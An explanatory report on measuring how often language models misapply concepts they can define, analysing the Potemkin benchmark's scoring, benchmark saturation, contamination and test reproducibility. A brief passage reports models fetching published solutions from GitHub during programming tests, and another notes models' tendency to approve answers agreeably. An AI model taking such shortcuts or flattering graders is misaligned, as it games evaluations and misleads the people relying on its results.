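# Tracking AI comprehension failures across model generations on fixed benchmarks

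## What comprehension failures are and why they are tracked

A comprehension failure occurs when an AI model misuses a concept even though it has shown the relevant knowledge, for instance by defining the concept correctly. The models discussed here are language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn patterns from very large collections of text and generate text in reply to requests. Researchers test them with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. A model's failure rate is the share of questions it gets wrong. A fixed benchmark stays the same for every model, so testers can see whether the failure rate falls from one release to the next.

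In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It answered correctly that the first and third lines rhyme, and the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing, and asked for a word that would make the poem ABAB. The word had to rhyme with "out", which ended the first line. GPT-4o supplied "soft", but when they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

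Two of those three answers are right, and together they contain everything needed to avoid the wrong one. "Soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", which end the second and fourth lines. That may hint at what went wrong, though one poem isn't enough to be sure. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with no houses behind them.

A correct definition from a person would normally be enough to show that they understood the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Exams can be short because of that regularity. A forum post, *Let’s look at another “LLMs lack true understanding” paper*, objects that students do memorise definitions and standard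 problems, and pass exams without understanding much. This is a fair criticism of the claim about people, and it bears on how surprising a model's failure should be. It is a weaker objection to the rhyme case, where the model also judged the rhyme correctly when asked about it separately, so a memorised definition can't be the whole explanation. A tracker doesn't have to decide how people compare, because it counts wrong uses by a model that has already given the right definition.

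The pattern also appears outside poetry. The thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes models that may accept "a person breathing" as a plausible event but reject "a dentist breathing". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the rhyme case as a gap between knowing and doing that occurs within language itself, and concludes that models' understanding in use is real but uneven. This unevenness makes tracking possible, since there would be no rate to follow if models always failed or never did.

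### Errors that look similar

Most wrong answers are something else, and they respond to different remedies, so it pays to keep them apart.

Sometimes a model lacks the knowledge a question requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. A model that has not learned about an Ethiopian custom would be unable to define it, so its failure is not a matter of misapplying something it knows.

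Calculation slips are harder to separate from comprehension failures. Suppose a model explains correctly how to carry digits and then gets one digit wrong in the sum of two twenty-digit numbers. As in the rhyme case, the rule is right and the result is wrong, but the sum takes some twenty steps, while the rhyme needed hardly any. Writing the steps out tends to help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models' performance at adding large numbers jumped once people prompted them to work step by step. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) gives the less clear example of an AI that can compose a sonnet but might still insist that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. Whether to call that a comprehension failure depends on what the same model answers when asked how decimal places work.

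A hallucinated fact is a false statement that a model presents as true, such as a citation of an article that nobody wrote. Such facts involve no rule that one could apply to new cases. Mancoridis and colleagues give "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" as an example of something that is not a concept. A model that gives the wrong year has only got a fact wrong, and a reader can catch the error with a reference book. A comprehension failure is harder to catch because no single answer reveals it. The answer "soft" looks like an ordinary mistake until one compares it with the model's correct definition, so a benchmark that scores each answer separately will count the mistake without identifying it as a comprehension failure.

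### What changes from one release to the next

A model generation is one of the successive releases in a developer's line of models. Generations are less uniform than the term suggests, and at least four things can change between releases.

One difference between model generations is scale, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside the network), the amount of training text, and the computation used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that, for the most compute-intensive models, training computation grows about fivefold a year and training datasets about two and a half times.

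Training data also change in content as well as quantity. Developers filter the data, remove duplicates and add text generated by other programs. Two models of equal scale may perform differently because one was trained on more annotated sonnets or on the test questions themselves.

Models are also trained further after pre-training, the first and largest stage, which gives them their general store of patterns. Developers fine-tune them on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model picks up skills that it might otherwise have been too small to learn.

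The last is reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model may use on intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and explained how it fit each line. A reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, then answered "coffee bean".

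Release dates are therefore a poor proxy for model size. OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later stages of training and from computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. It adds that most evidence for the benefit of reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about how far the benefit extends to other subjects. Rhyme schemes and cognitive biases are very different from both subjects, so a tracker can't assume that comprehension failures have fallen at the same rate as errors in algebra. Developers also don't disclose enough for outsiders to look up what changed between models, with the partial exception of reasoning effort, which many services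 let users set.

### What a tracker has to find out

Suppose an older model misuses concepts in 40% of its answers on a fixed benchmark and its successor does so in 25%. The measured rate fell, but we still need to ask whether the ability to use concepts correctly changed, and what caused the change.

The question about the measured rate comes first because a fifteen-point difference may overstate the real one. Results on a short test vary with the questions sampled, and they also depend on the exact wording of the prompt. If the tester changed the instructions between the two runs, the difference may come from the instructions rather than the models.

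Even a real fall in the failure rate doesn't prove that the model's ability has improved. The questions or their answers may have entered the newer model's training data, which researchers call contamination, and the model may then reproduce the answer to a rhyme puzzle without being any better at rhyme. Most developers don't currently track or disclose contamination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model may also improve while errors in the answer key hold its score down. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, said at a workshop he helped to organise that the field needs to move from asking whether AI can pass a test to asking what underlying capability the test reveals, Stanford HAI reports.

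A comparison of two releases usually varies all four factors at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to any improvement. The addition of large numbers provides a better comparison, because performance jumped after the prompt changed, whereas increases in scale had not brought gradual improvement. Researchers tracking comprehension failures would want similar comparisons that change one factor and hold the rest constant.

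### Why forecasters care

Total benchmark scores can rise very fast. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a chart in which models' scores on PhD-level science questions rose from 33%, near chance, to 70%, about expert level, within 15 months. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of such questions, was 94.1%, according to the survey *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026). The same survey lists a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Someone who extrapolates from such trends will expect most errors to be gone soon.

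A model's total score can rise even if it fails one kind of question as often as before. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of which ask a model to apply a concept it can define, and every model fails half of those 50. An older model scores 70%, so it makes 300 errors, of which 25, or about 8%, are comprehension failures. Its successor scores 95% and makes only 50 errors, but it still has 25 comprehension failures, which are now half of its errors. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that a single accuracy score can hide differences between subskills, and they recommend reporting separate results for groups of questions.

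How a forecaster interprets the 25 persistent errors depends on which view of AI progress they are testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current abilities as "jagged", meaning that the same system excels on difficult benchmarks and fails at some basic tasks, and its expert writers are unsure whether the present shortcomings will be resolved. A series of measurements of one kind of failure provides direct evidence on that question, which another record total does not. These failures also matter in practice because people tend to trust fluent, confident answers, and a correct explanation gives them a natural reason to trust the application that follows it.

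### Why long series are rare

The scores that developers publish with each release mostly can't be used to track successive models on a fixed benchmark, because developers stop publishing them. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected the official results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 52 benchmarks. Once a developer's models had scored high on a benchmark, the developer tended to report later models' scores on it less often or not at all, and newer benchmarks took its place. On 27 of the 52 benchmarks, a model from at least one of the developers had scored 80% or higher. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. The 80% threshold is arbitrary and the paper covers only three developers, but the turnover is clear.

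Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models all score so alike that it no longer helps anyone choose between them. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the size of gap that chance would produce. If the result is R, their index is exp(−R²), so identical scores give an index of 1. "High" saturation starts at 0.7, where the gap is about 0.6 of a standard error. On this index, 29 of 60 text benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. That count depends on a debatable choice, because the formula treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which enlarges the standard error and makes the top models look more alike. With the full n, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band, so the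 ranking is more reliable than the count of 29.

The habit has continued into 2026. In August, Agarwal and Jain looked for results on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found none for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, had published scores of 90.6 and 98.6 respectively. They caution that when a score is missing, the developer may not have run the test, may have run it without publishing the result, or may have left it out for strategic reasons. Short records are common across the field. Even three points in time are barely enough to show a trend, and *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* reports that only 661 of the 1,318 language-task benchmarks with at least one published result had that many or more.

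Scores on a replacement benchmark can't extend the old benchmark's record, so testers have to keep giving new models the old questions. Scores often drop when a harder test arrives, and Deveci and Ataman point out that the drop may come from the greater difficulty or from contamination that had inflated the earlier scores. They also consider it generally unknown whether saturation itself comes mainly from ability or from contamination. Dropping a saturated test is especially unfortunate for tracking comprehension failures. A developer who abandons a test at 95% ends the series just when the remaining errors are few enough to read one by one, and when a persistent kind of error would make up most of them.

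## How a concept-application benchmark measures failure

A concept-application benchmark asks a model to use a concept, for instance by recognising or producing examples of it, rather than define it. Mancoridis and colleagues built theirs around 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), and eleven psychological biases. Some are familiar, such as analogy and the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on with something only because one has already spent money or effort on it. Others are less familiar, such as accismus, the feigned refusal of something one wants.

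Each model first had to define each concept. If the definition was correct, the researchers gave the model three kinds of task. In classification, the model determines whether a text is an example of the concept. In generation, it writes an example that meets certain conditions, such as a haiku about friendship that contains the word "shield". In editing, it changes a text so that it becomes an example or stops being one, for example by filling a gap in a haiku. The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on these tasks for concepts the model defined correctly. GPT-4o's attempt to rhyme "soft" with "out" illustrates this kind of failure but doesn't count towards the results, because the ABAB rhyme scheme isn't one of the 32 concepts.

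### Why the definition comes first

Mancoridis and colleagues use a small piece of formal theory to explain why a wrong answer means more after a correct definition. They define an interpretation of a concept as a rule, f, that assigns each relevant text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f∗, is correct. For the haiku, f∗ accepts poems with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables has a different f, which accepts 5-8-5 poems and rejects real haiku.

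Suppose people held only three interpretations of the haiku: the correct one, the one with eight syllables in the middle, and a lax one that accepts any poem of three lines. A tester could then find out who understands haiku by asking only whether a poem of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku. Only people with the correct interpretation would say no. That question is a keystone. In general, a keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f∗ on all of them must be f∗ itself. "Minimal" means the tester can't drop a question without losing that guarantee. The relevant texts include definitions as well as examples, so a definition can serve as a keystone too.

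The guarantee holds only for the interpretations that people have. A model might, for example, accept poems of five, seven and five syllables unless they mention the sea. It would pass the test by rejecting the poem with eight syllables in the middle, but it would misjudge every haiku about the sea. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, and each text that such a model misjudges is a potemkin. They conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. That condition is stricter than necessary, because it would be enough that no wrong interpretation a model might have can pass the keystone.

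The theory fits poorly with models that have no stable rule. An interpretation gives one answer for each text, but GPT-4o contradicted itself about its own rhyme. This doesn't affect the potemkin rate, which only counts wrong answers, but a high rate need not reflect a definite misconception.

### Where the questions and answers came from

The seven models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude-3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini-2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama-3.3 (70B), Alibaba's Qwen2-VL (72B), and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Their developers released them in 2024 or early 2025 and have since replaced them, so their results are a starting point for comparing model generations but provide little evidence about current models. The researchers marked all 224 definitions themselves. For example, a definition of the Shakespearean sonnet passed only if it gave the full rhyme scheme and stated that the whole poem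 is in iambic pentameter.

The sources of the other questions and the people or programs that marked the answers varied with the subject.

| | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of classification examples | The researchers and recent poetry competitions | Economics PhD students | 40 posts from a Reddit forum |
| Classification answers per model | 120 | 90 | 80 |
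| Who marked generation and editing | The researchers | A computer program | Psychologists |
| Generation answers per model | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Editing answers per model | 12 | 90 | 11 |

For literary techniques and game theory, each concept had five true examples and five false ones. The Reddit posts came from the forum r/AmIOverreacting, where people describe a quarrel or a worry and ask whether they are overreacting. The researchers paired each post with two biases from the list. Three psychologists, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, judged whether the writer showed each bias, and their majority judgment became the correct answer.

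Game theory supplies 90 of each model's 113 editing answers, so the overall editing score mostly measures how well a model changes payoff tables. It would barely rise if a model got much better at poetry. Generation is spread more evenly but has only one answer for each concept. Anyone who reruns the benchmark should also recount the data, because the paper's total of 3,159 labelled data points doesn't match its breakdown. The three application tasks add up to 3,045 answers, and the definitions bring that to 3,269.

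Generation tasks also test more than the concept. For literary techniques, the researchers drew a theme, a rule of form and a compulsory word at random from three lists. One prompt might ask for an example that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes "gravity". Because the draws were independent, another could forbid adjectives while requiring the word "red". In game theory, a model might have to produce a table of nine outcomes in which a specified number are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. One game-theory condition looks impossible if taken literally. It requires all the payoffs in a symmetric game to be different, whichever player they belong to, but two players who choose the same action in such a game receive the same payoff. The checking program may have applied a looser rule, and the problem affects at most one of a model's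 nine game-theory answers. Still, Mancoridis and colleagues say that generated examples were checked for whether they met the constraints, so some failures may be otherwise good examples that broke a side condition.

### The results and the doubled column

The models defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). The next table gives the potemkin rates that Mancoridis and colleagues report. They doubled the classification rates before publishing them, so an added column halves those rates to show the share of answers that were wrong.

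| Model | Classify, scaled | Classify, raw | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

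The error rate is doubled because classification questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses at random gets half of them right. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its error rate is (1 − k)/2, and twice that is 1 − k, the share on which it guessed. On this reading, a scaled rate of 0.55 means that the models guessed on 55% of the questions, although they got only about 28% wrong. Both rates are legitimate, but the scaled one assumes that errors come from guessing. A model with a firm misconception is not guessing, and its scaled rate could exceed 1. The raw rate is simpler for comparing releases because it doesn't depend on why the errors occurred.

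The scaling has already misled one careful reader, who questioned the paper's view of exams in a forum post. The reader also suspected that the doubling was there to make the numbers bigger, and published a corrected table with all three columns halved, which gave generation and editing overall error rates of 20%. According to the paper's captions, however, the researchers scaled only the classification values, and the standard errors confirm this. Each model gave roughly 30 scored generation answers, so an error rate of 43% has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 0.09, which is the figure printed beside Llama-3.3's 0.43. If 0.43 were a doubled rate, the standard error would have doubled too, to about 0.15. In the breakdown by subject, Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL have a rate of 1.00 for generation in game theory, with a standard error of zero, so they got every answer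 wrong. A doubled 50% would also appear as 1.00, but its standard error wouldn't be zero.

The correct overall error rates are about 28% for classification and 40% for both generation and editing. The critic was right that the mixture of scales makes the table hard to read, but his correction understates the error rates in two of the three tasks by half.

In the conference proceedings version of the paper, the main table gives the overall classification rate as 0.44. This must be a misprint, because the lowest rate for any of the seven models is 0.47. The seven rates average 0.547, and the appendix of the same version gives the overall rate as 0.55.

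The overall rates also average over large differences between subjects. In game theory, the average model got about 21% of classification questions wrong but failed about 71% of the generation tasks. The pattern is reversed for psychological biases, where the models failed only about 16% of the time at writing an example (Claude-3.5 never failed) but disagreed with the psychologists on about 35% of the Reddit judgements. A model that can write a convincing example of catastrophising presumably understands the concept to some degree, so the disagreements may come from difficulty reading long, untidy accounts of quarrels, or from problems with the answer key. In game theory, the models could often recognise a correct example, which suggests that they failed to generate one because the numerical conditions were hard to meet. Anyone who reported only the overall rate could therefore mistake an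 improvement in arithmetic for an improvement in understanding.

The potemkin rate counts only concepts the model defined correctly, so it can rise when a newer model gets more definitions right. Qwen2-VL's rate for literary generation is 0.67, and its standard error is consistent with six wrong answers out of nine, so three of the twelve literary concepts were evidently excluded because the model defined them wrongly. Suppose its successor defines all twelve correctly, gives the same answers on the old nine and fails on the three new ones. Its rate rises to 0.75, or nine out of twelve, although none of its answers got worse. It is therefore worth publishing each model's rate alongside the rate for the concepts that both models defined correctly.

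### When models judge their own examples

A wrong answer may come from a consistent mistake, like that of a person who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables, or from a model that contradicts itself. To separate the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five examples and five non-examples of every concept, for a total of 2,880 texts. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an example of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the rate at which the model's answer contradicted what it had been asked to write, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 is the score expected from random guessing.

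The overall score was 0.22, which means that the models gave contradictory answers on about 11% of the texts. The score was 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.64 for GPT-4o. Claude-3.5 scored 1.04 in game theory, so its answers were contradictory slightly more often than random answers would have been.

Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a related weakness found by other researchers. In their study, presented at a machine-learning conference in Vienna, GPT-4 and other models often couldn't correctly answer questions about text and images that AI had generated. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI, one of the researchers, called this a paradox because people need to understand something before they can write it correctly.

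Incoherence measures whether a model's answers contradict each other, not whether they are wrong. A model that consistently accepted the eight-syllable line would have an incoherence score of 0 and fail most questions about haiku. The score can also penalise a correct judgement. If a model writes a bad slant rhyme and later labels it as bad, that counts as incoherence, whereas a model that writes an equally bad one and labels it as good gets a perfect score.

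The paper's introduction attributes potemkins to incoherence as well as to misunderstood concepts. The published numbers give this little support. DeepSeek-R1 had an incoherence score of only 0.04 but failed 52% of the editing tasks. GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 were by far the least coherent models but had the two lowest failure rates in editing, although GPT-4o's lead over the next models was negligible. Seven models are too few to rule out a connection, but the incoherence score can't replace the potemkin rate, so a tracker would need to follow both.

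### The automated procedure and its lower bound

Marking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a procedure in which the model does most of the work:

1. The researchers give the model a question from MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, and continue only if it answers correctly.
2. The model writes five new questions that test the same concept.
3. It answers each of them.
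4. It also produces a spoiled version of each answer, with a subtle error that someone who knows the concept would notice.
5. In a separate query, the same model grades an answer as correct or incorrect.

The benchmark includes spoiled answers because models tend to be agreeable, and a model that approved of everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The expected grade is "correct" for an ordinary answer and "incorrect" for a spoiled one, and any other grade counts as a potemkin. The researchers doubled the resulting rate, again because random grading would be right half the time. The doubled rate was 0.62 overall, ranging from 0.36 for Claude-3.5 to 0.86 for Gemini-2.0.

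In the paper's example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that the two people are third cousins. When asked to grade this answer, the model marked it wrong. The answer was right because the two people share great-great-grandparents, so the mistake here was in the grading.

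Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on the true rate of potemkins. They argue that a model that rejects its own answer has made at least one mistake, because either the answer was wrong or the model failed to recognise that it was right. The procedure misses cases where the model accepts its own wrong answer, so the true share of failures must be at least as large as the share of disagreements.

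That argument holds for the raw rate of disagreement, which is about 31%, but not for twice that rate. If a model answers every question correctly but wrongly rejects 31% of its answers when it grades them, it has made a mistake on 31% of the questions. Its published score would be 0.62, so the supposed lower bound would be twice the true share. The score is a lower bound on twice the failure rate, but readers will naturally take "at least 0.62" to mean that models fail on at least 62% of questions, which the procedure does not support.

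Even the 31% needs careful interpretation, because the argument is about a model rejecting its real answers, while the published score also includes the spoiled ones. A model may fail to spoil an answer properly, for example by changing a detail that leaves it correct. If it then grades the answer as correct, the procedure counts a potemkin even though the grade was accurate. The failure to spoil the answer may have as much to do with following instructions as with understanding the concept. Lenient grading also has a large effect. A model that approves every answer will be wrong about all the spoiled ones, and if these make up half the total, its score will be 1.

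The instructions to the grader could have the opposite effect. The grader is told to mark an answer correct only if everything in it is right, including the reasoning, so it might reject a correct answer over a loose sentence in the explanation. Some model-written questions may also be ambiguous and have more than one defensible answer. The researchers considered whether models would write irrelevant questions and report that they didn't find this to be a problem when they looked, but a relevant question can still be ambiguous.

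These complications may help explain an oddity the forum critic noticed. Although o3-mini almost never contradicted itself about the 32 concepts, it scored 0.66 on the automated procedure, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46. The cautious reading of the overall result is that the models gave an unexpected grade about 31% of the time, for a mixture of reasons that a single score can't separate. Another drawback for tracking is that each model writes its own questions, so two models never take the same test.

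### The keystone argument

Mancoridis and colleagues want to show more than that models make mistakes. They argue that their results undermine the use of human exams to measure what models understand. One can set out the argument in five steps:

1. A test shows that someone understands a concept if nobody who misunderstands it could pass.
2. For people, giving a correct definition is such a test.
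3. Models that give correct definitions often misuse the concepts.
4. Models therefore misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not.
5. Exams written for people rule out only the misunderstandings that people have, so a model can pass one without understanding the subject.

The first step is nearly a definition of a good test, and few would dispute it. The benchmark measured whether models misuse concepts they can define, and the claim that they do holds up even after allowing for the odd conditions and the doubled column. The conclusion about exams goes well beyond the data. A university-level exam contains dozens of questions, many of which ask students to apply what they know. The benchmark shows that one correct definition is a poor guide to whether a model can use a concept, but the researchers didn't test whether a high score on a long exam full of applications is an equally poor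 guide. Their automated procedure did start from exam questions, but only one at a time.

The paper's weakest premise is that people who can define a concept have understood it. The paper says "we have faith" that this is true of haiku, and it may be, but teachers have known for decades that it isn't true of other subjects.

The best evidence comes from physics. Newton's third law states that when one object pushes another, the other pushes back with equal force, and most students can recite it. The Force Concept Inventory, a 1992 multiple-choice test of basic mechanics, checks whether they can use it. One question asks whether a large truck or a small car exerts the greater force on the other in a head-on collision. The forces are equal, but many students choose the truck. David Hestenes, one of the test's designers, reported in 1998 that nearly 80% of students could state the third law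 at the start of an introductory university course, while fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end. When professors first saw the questions, most thought they were too trivial to be informative, and they were shocked by how badly their own students did.

Teaching materials describe the same pattern. According to a lesson on PhysPort, a website for physics teachers, students typically reason that when a truck hits a parked car, the car must feel the bigger force because it reacts more. A note to instructors in the University of Maryland's *Teaching Physics with the Physics Suite* warns that even when a teacher states Newton's third law clearly and adds that it always holds, many students still assume that it applies only when the two objects are alike.

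People can be inconsistent as well as wrong. *The role of competing knowledge structures in undermining learning* followed students through a course with tests and interviews. Some naive ideas about Newton's third law had largely disappeared after a semester, but one inconsistent way of thinking persisted and may have grown stronger with teaching. When a question's wording reminded students of Newton's second law, which relates the net force on an object to its acceleration, they were more likely to reason about net force even where this was inappropriate. The same student could therefore answer correctly or incorrectly depending on the wording, much like a model that defines a concept in one query and misuses it in the next.

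Mancoridis and colleagues claim that human misunderstandings are few and regular, and that a correct definition rules them out. The physics research fits the claim about regularity well. Large numbers of students make the same mistake for the same reason, and a multiple-choice test can catch them because its designers know which wrong answers to offer. But the research contradicts the claim about definitions, at least for concepts that clash with everyday experience. Without that claim, the measured failures of models to apply concepts they can define are still real, but they don't by themselves show that models misunderstand in ways people do not.

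Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a definition alone may be too weak a keystone, just as a teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student understands it. So they simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and k correct classifications, and estimated how often a model that met the requirement would answer ten further application questions correctly. The estimate was 0.19 with the definition alone and 0.40 with four classifications added, an improvement they describe as modest.

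That description is debatable, since the figure more than doubled and the paper's wording suggests that all ten questions had to be answered correctly. If each answer is independent and equally likely to be correct, 0.19 corresponds to about 85% accuracy on a single question, and 0.40 to about 91%. Even a person who got 95% of such questions right would get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. A score of 0.40 therefore falls short of reliable understanding, but models could get that score while usually applying the concept correctly. The simulation also left out models that did no better than chance, so its results may overstate how well the whole group performed.

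Their other reply, which Mancoridis and colleagues give in their summary for general readers, is that models fail simpler tasks that anyone with a true understanding would handle easily. The paper's appendix collects failures that they judge a person would not make, and some are convincing. Asked for a line that would show a writer falling for the sunk cost fallacy, one model suggested that the writer say they don't want to waste any more time arguing, which is the opposite of the fallacy. A slant rhyme is a pair of words that sound nearly alike, but another model offered "glow" and "leather". It is hard to imagine a person making that mistake just after defining the term.

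Other examples are less clear. In one, the model had to write a line showing the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice us. It wrote that the speaker feels as if all eyes are on them, even though they know this probably isn't true. The researchers count this as a failure, presumably because someone who knows nobody is watching isn't overestimating anything. But many people would write a similar line, and many teachers would accept it.

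The researchers picked these cases to illustrate errors that people wouldn't make, so the collection can show that such errors exist but not how common they are. The failures with "leather" and "soft" do seem unlike a physics student's mistakes, because the rules are so simple and nothing in everyday experience contradicts them. But a person who could define accismus or a mixed-strategy equilibrium might also fail to produce a correct example under several extra conditions. The researchers published no human score on the same tasks, so the share of failures peculiar to models is unknown.

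## Running the same test on successive models

The seven models in the potemkin study have all had successors, and the obvious next step is to give those successors the same test. Setting a new model's score beside the figures from 2025 isn't enough, because a score depends on how the tester ran the test as well as on the model. A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Freeze the questions, the prompts and the scoring code before running any model.
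2. Record each model's exact version, the date, the reasoning effort, the tools the model may use, and the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into its answers.
3. Run the old and new models in the same week.
4. Ask each question several times.
5. Keep every answer in full, including those that the scoring code can't read.

Freezing the prompts means saving the finished text as well as the program that produces it. Mancoridis and colleagues drew the side conditions for their literary generation tasks at random, so a tester who draws again might ask one model for an example about friendship and its successor for one without pronouns. A written description of the test isn't enough either. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and looked for nine settings in each, such as the prompt template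 and the rule for extracting answers. They couldn't reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone. One benchmark's paper specified random sampling, but its published code in effect made the model choose the most likely continuation every time. One model's scores differed by 40 points between the two versions.

The date of a test run matters because the harness, the software that sends the prompts, provides any tools and extracts the answers, changes too. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a finding that popular harnesses for programming tasks ship more than two releases a day. If the old and new models run in the same week with the same harness release, an update can't affect only one of them.

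The record of each test should list the tools the model could use, because a model with web access may look up an answer instead of working it out. Liu and Han used programming problems from public projects. In their early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Each question needs to be asked several times because models don't always give the same answer twice. When Liu and Han reran unchanged setups on 45 hard programming tasks, about 13% of the tasks typically switched between pass and fail. A single run can't distinguish a question that a model always gets wrong from one that it gets wrong half the time, and this difference matters when looking for persistent items, the questions that successive models keep failing. Requests for definitions need repeating too. A model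 might define accismus correctly in four tries out of five, and the tester should decide beforehand whether that counts as knowing the definition.

### What "the same benchmark" can mean

Classification is the easiest part of the potemkin benchmark to rerun. The poems, games, Reddit posts and correct answers stay the same, so a program can mark a new model's answers immediately. Any errors in the answer key are at least the same for every model.

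Generation and editing have no answer key because every model writes something different. A program marks the game-theory answers, so marking them is as repeatable as marking classification. People have to mark the other 46 answers from each model (23 for generation and 23 for editing), as well as the 32 definitions used to decide which concepts count.

Human marking standards can drift. Suppose a strict marker fails 10 of an older model's 23 generated examples, or 43%, and a more lenient marker would have passed two of those ten. If the lenient marker then grades a successor whose examples are equally good, only 8 of 23 will fail, or 35%, and the graph will show progress that didn't happen. Marking definitions leniently can instead raise the potemkin rate, because it includes concepts that the model defined only partly correctly.

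In the original study, each psychologist marked all seven models' answers for the concepts assigned to them, so a strict marker was equally strict with every model. A model tested a year later may be marked to a different standard. The best remedy is to shuffle the older models' saved answers with the new ones, remove the model names, and have the same people mark them all. Comparing the new marks on the old answers with the original marks also shows how far the standard has moved.

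In the automated procedure, each model writes its own questions, so the test isn't fixed. The exam questions it starts from also differ in practice, because only those the model answered correctly count. A stronger model answers more of the hard ones correctly and then has to write and answer questions on harder material, so its score could get worse because it knows more. A tester could keep most of the idea by freezing one set of questions and having every model answer those and grade its own answers, so that the scores at least refer to the same questions.

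### Settings that move the score

Reasoning effort can change a score more than a new release does. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models on puzzles about Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move from place to place under fixed rules. In one kind of puzzle, the model must find the smallest number of moves that will put a given number of tokens in a given place. Several models were run at more than one level of effort. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the hardest puzzles, where guessing would give about 25%.

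| Model | Medium effort | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.3 | 59.8 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.1 | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.6 | 55.0 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks last of the three at medium effort and first at extra high, and its two scores differ by 46.5 points. Moving from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 added only 3.7 points at medium effort. A tester who ran an old model at high effort and its successor at medium could easily record a decline caused entirely by the settings.

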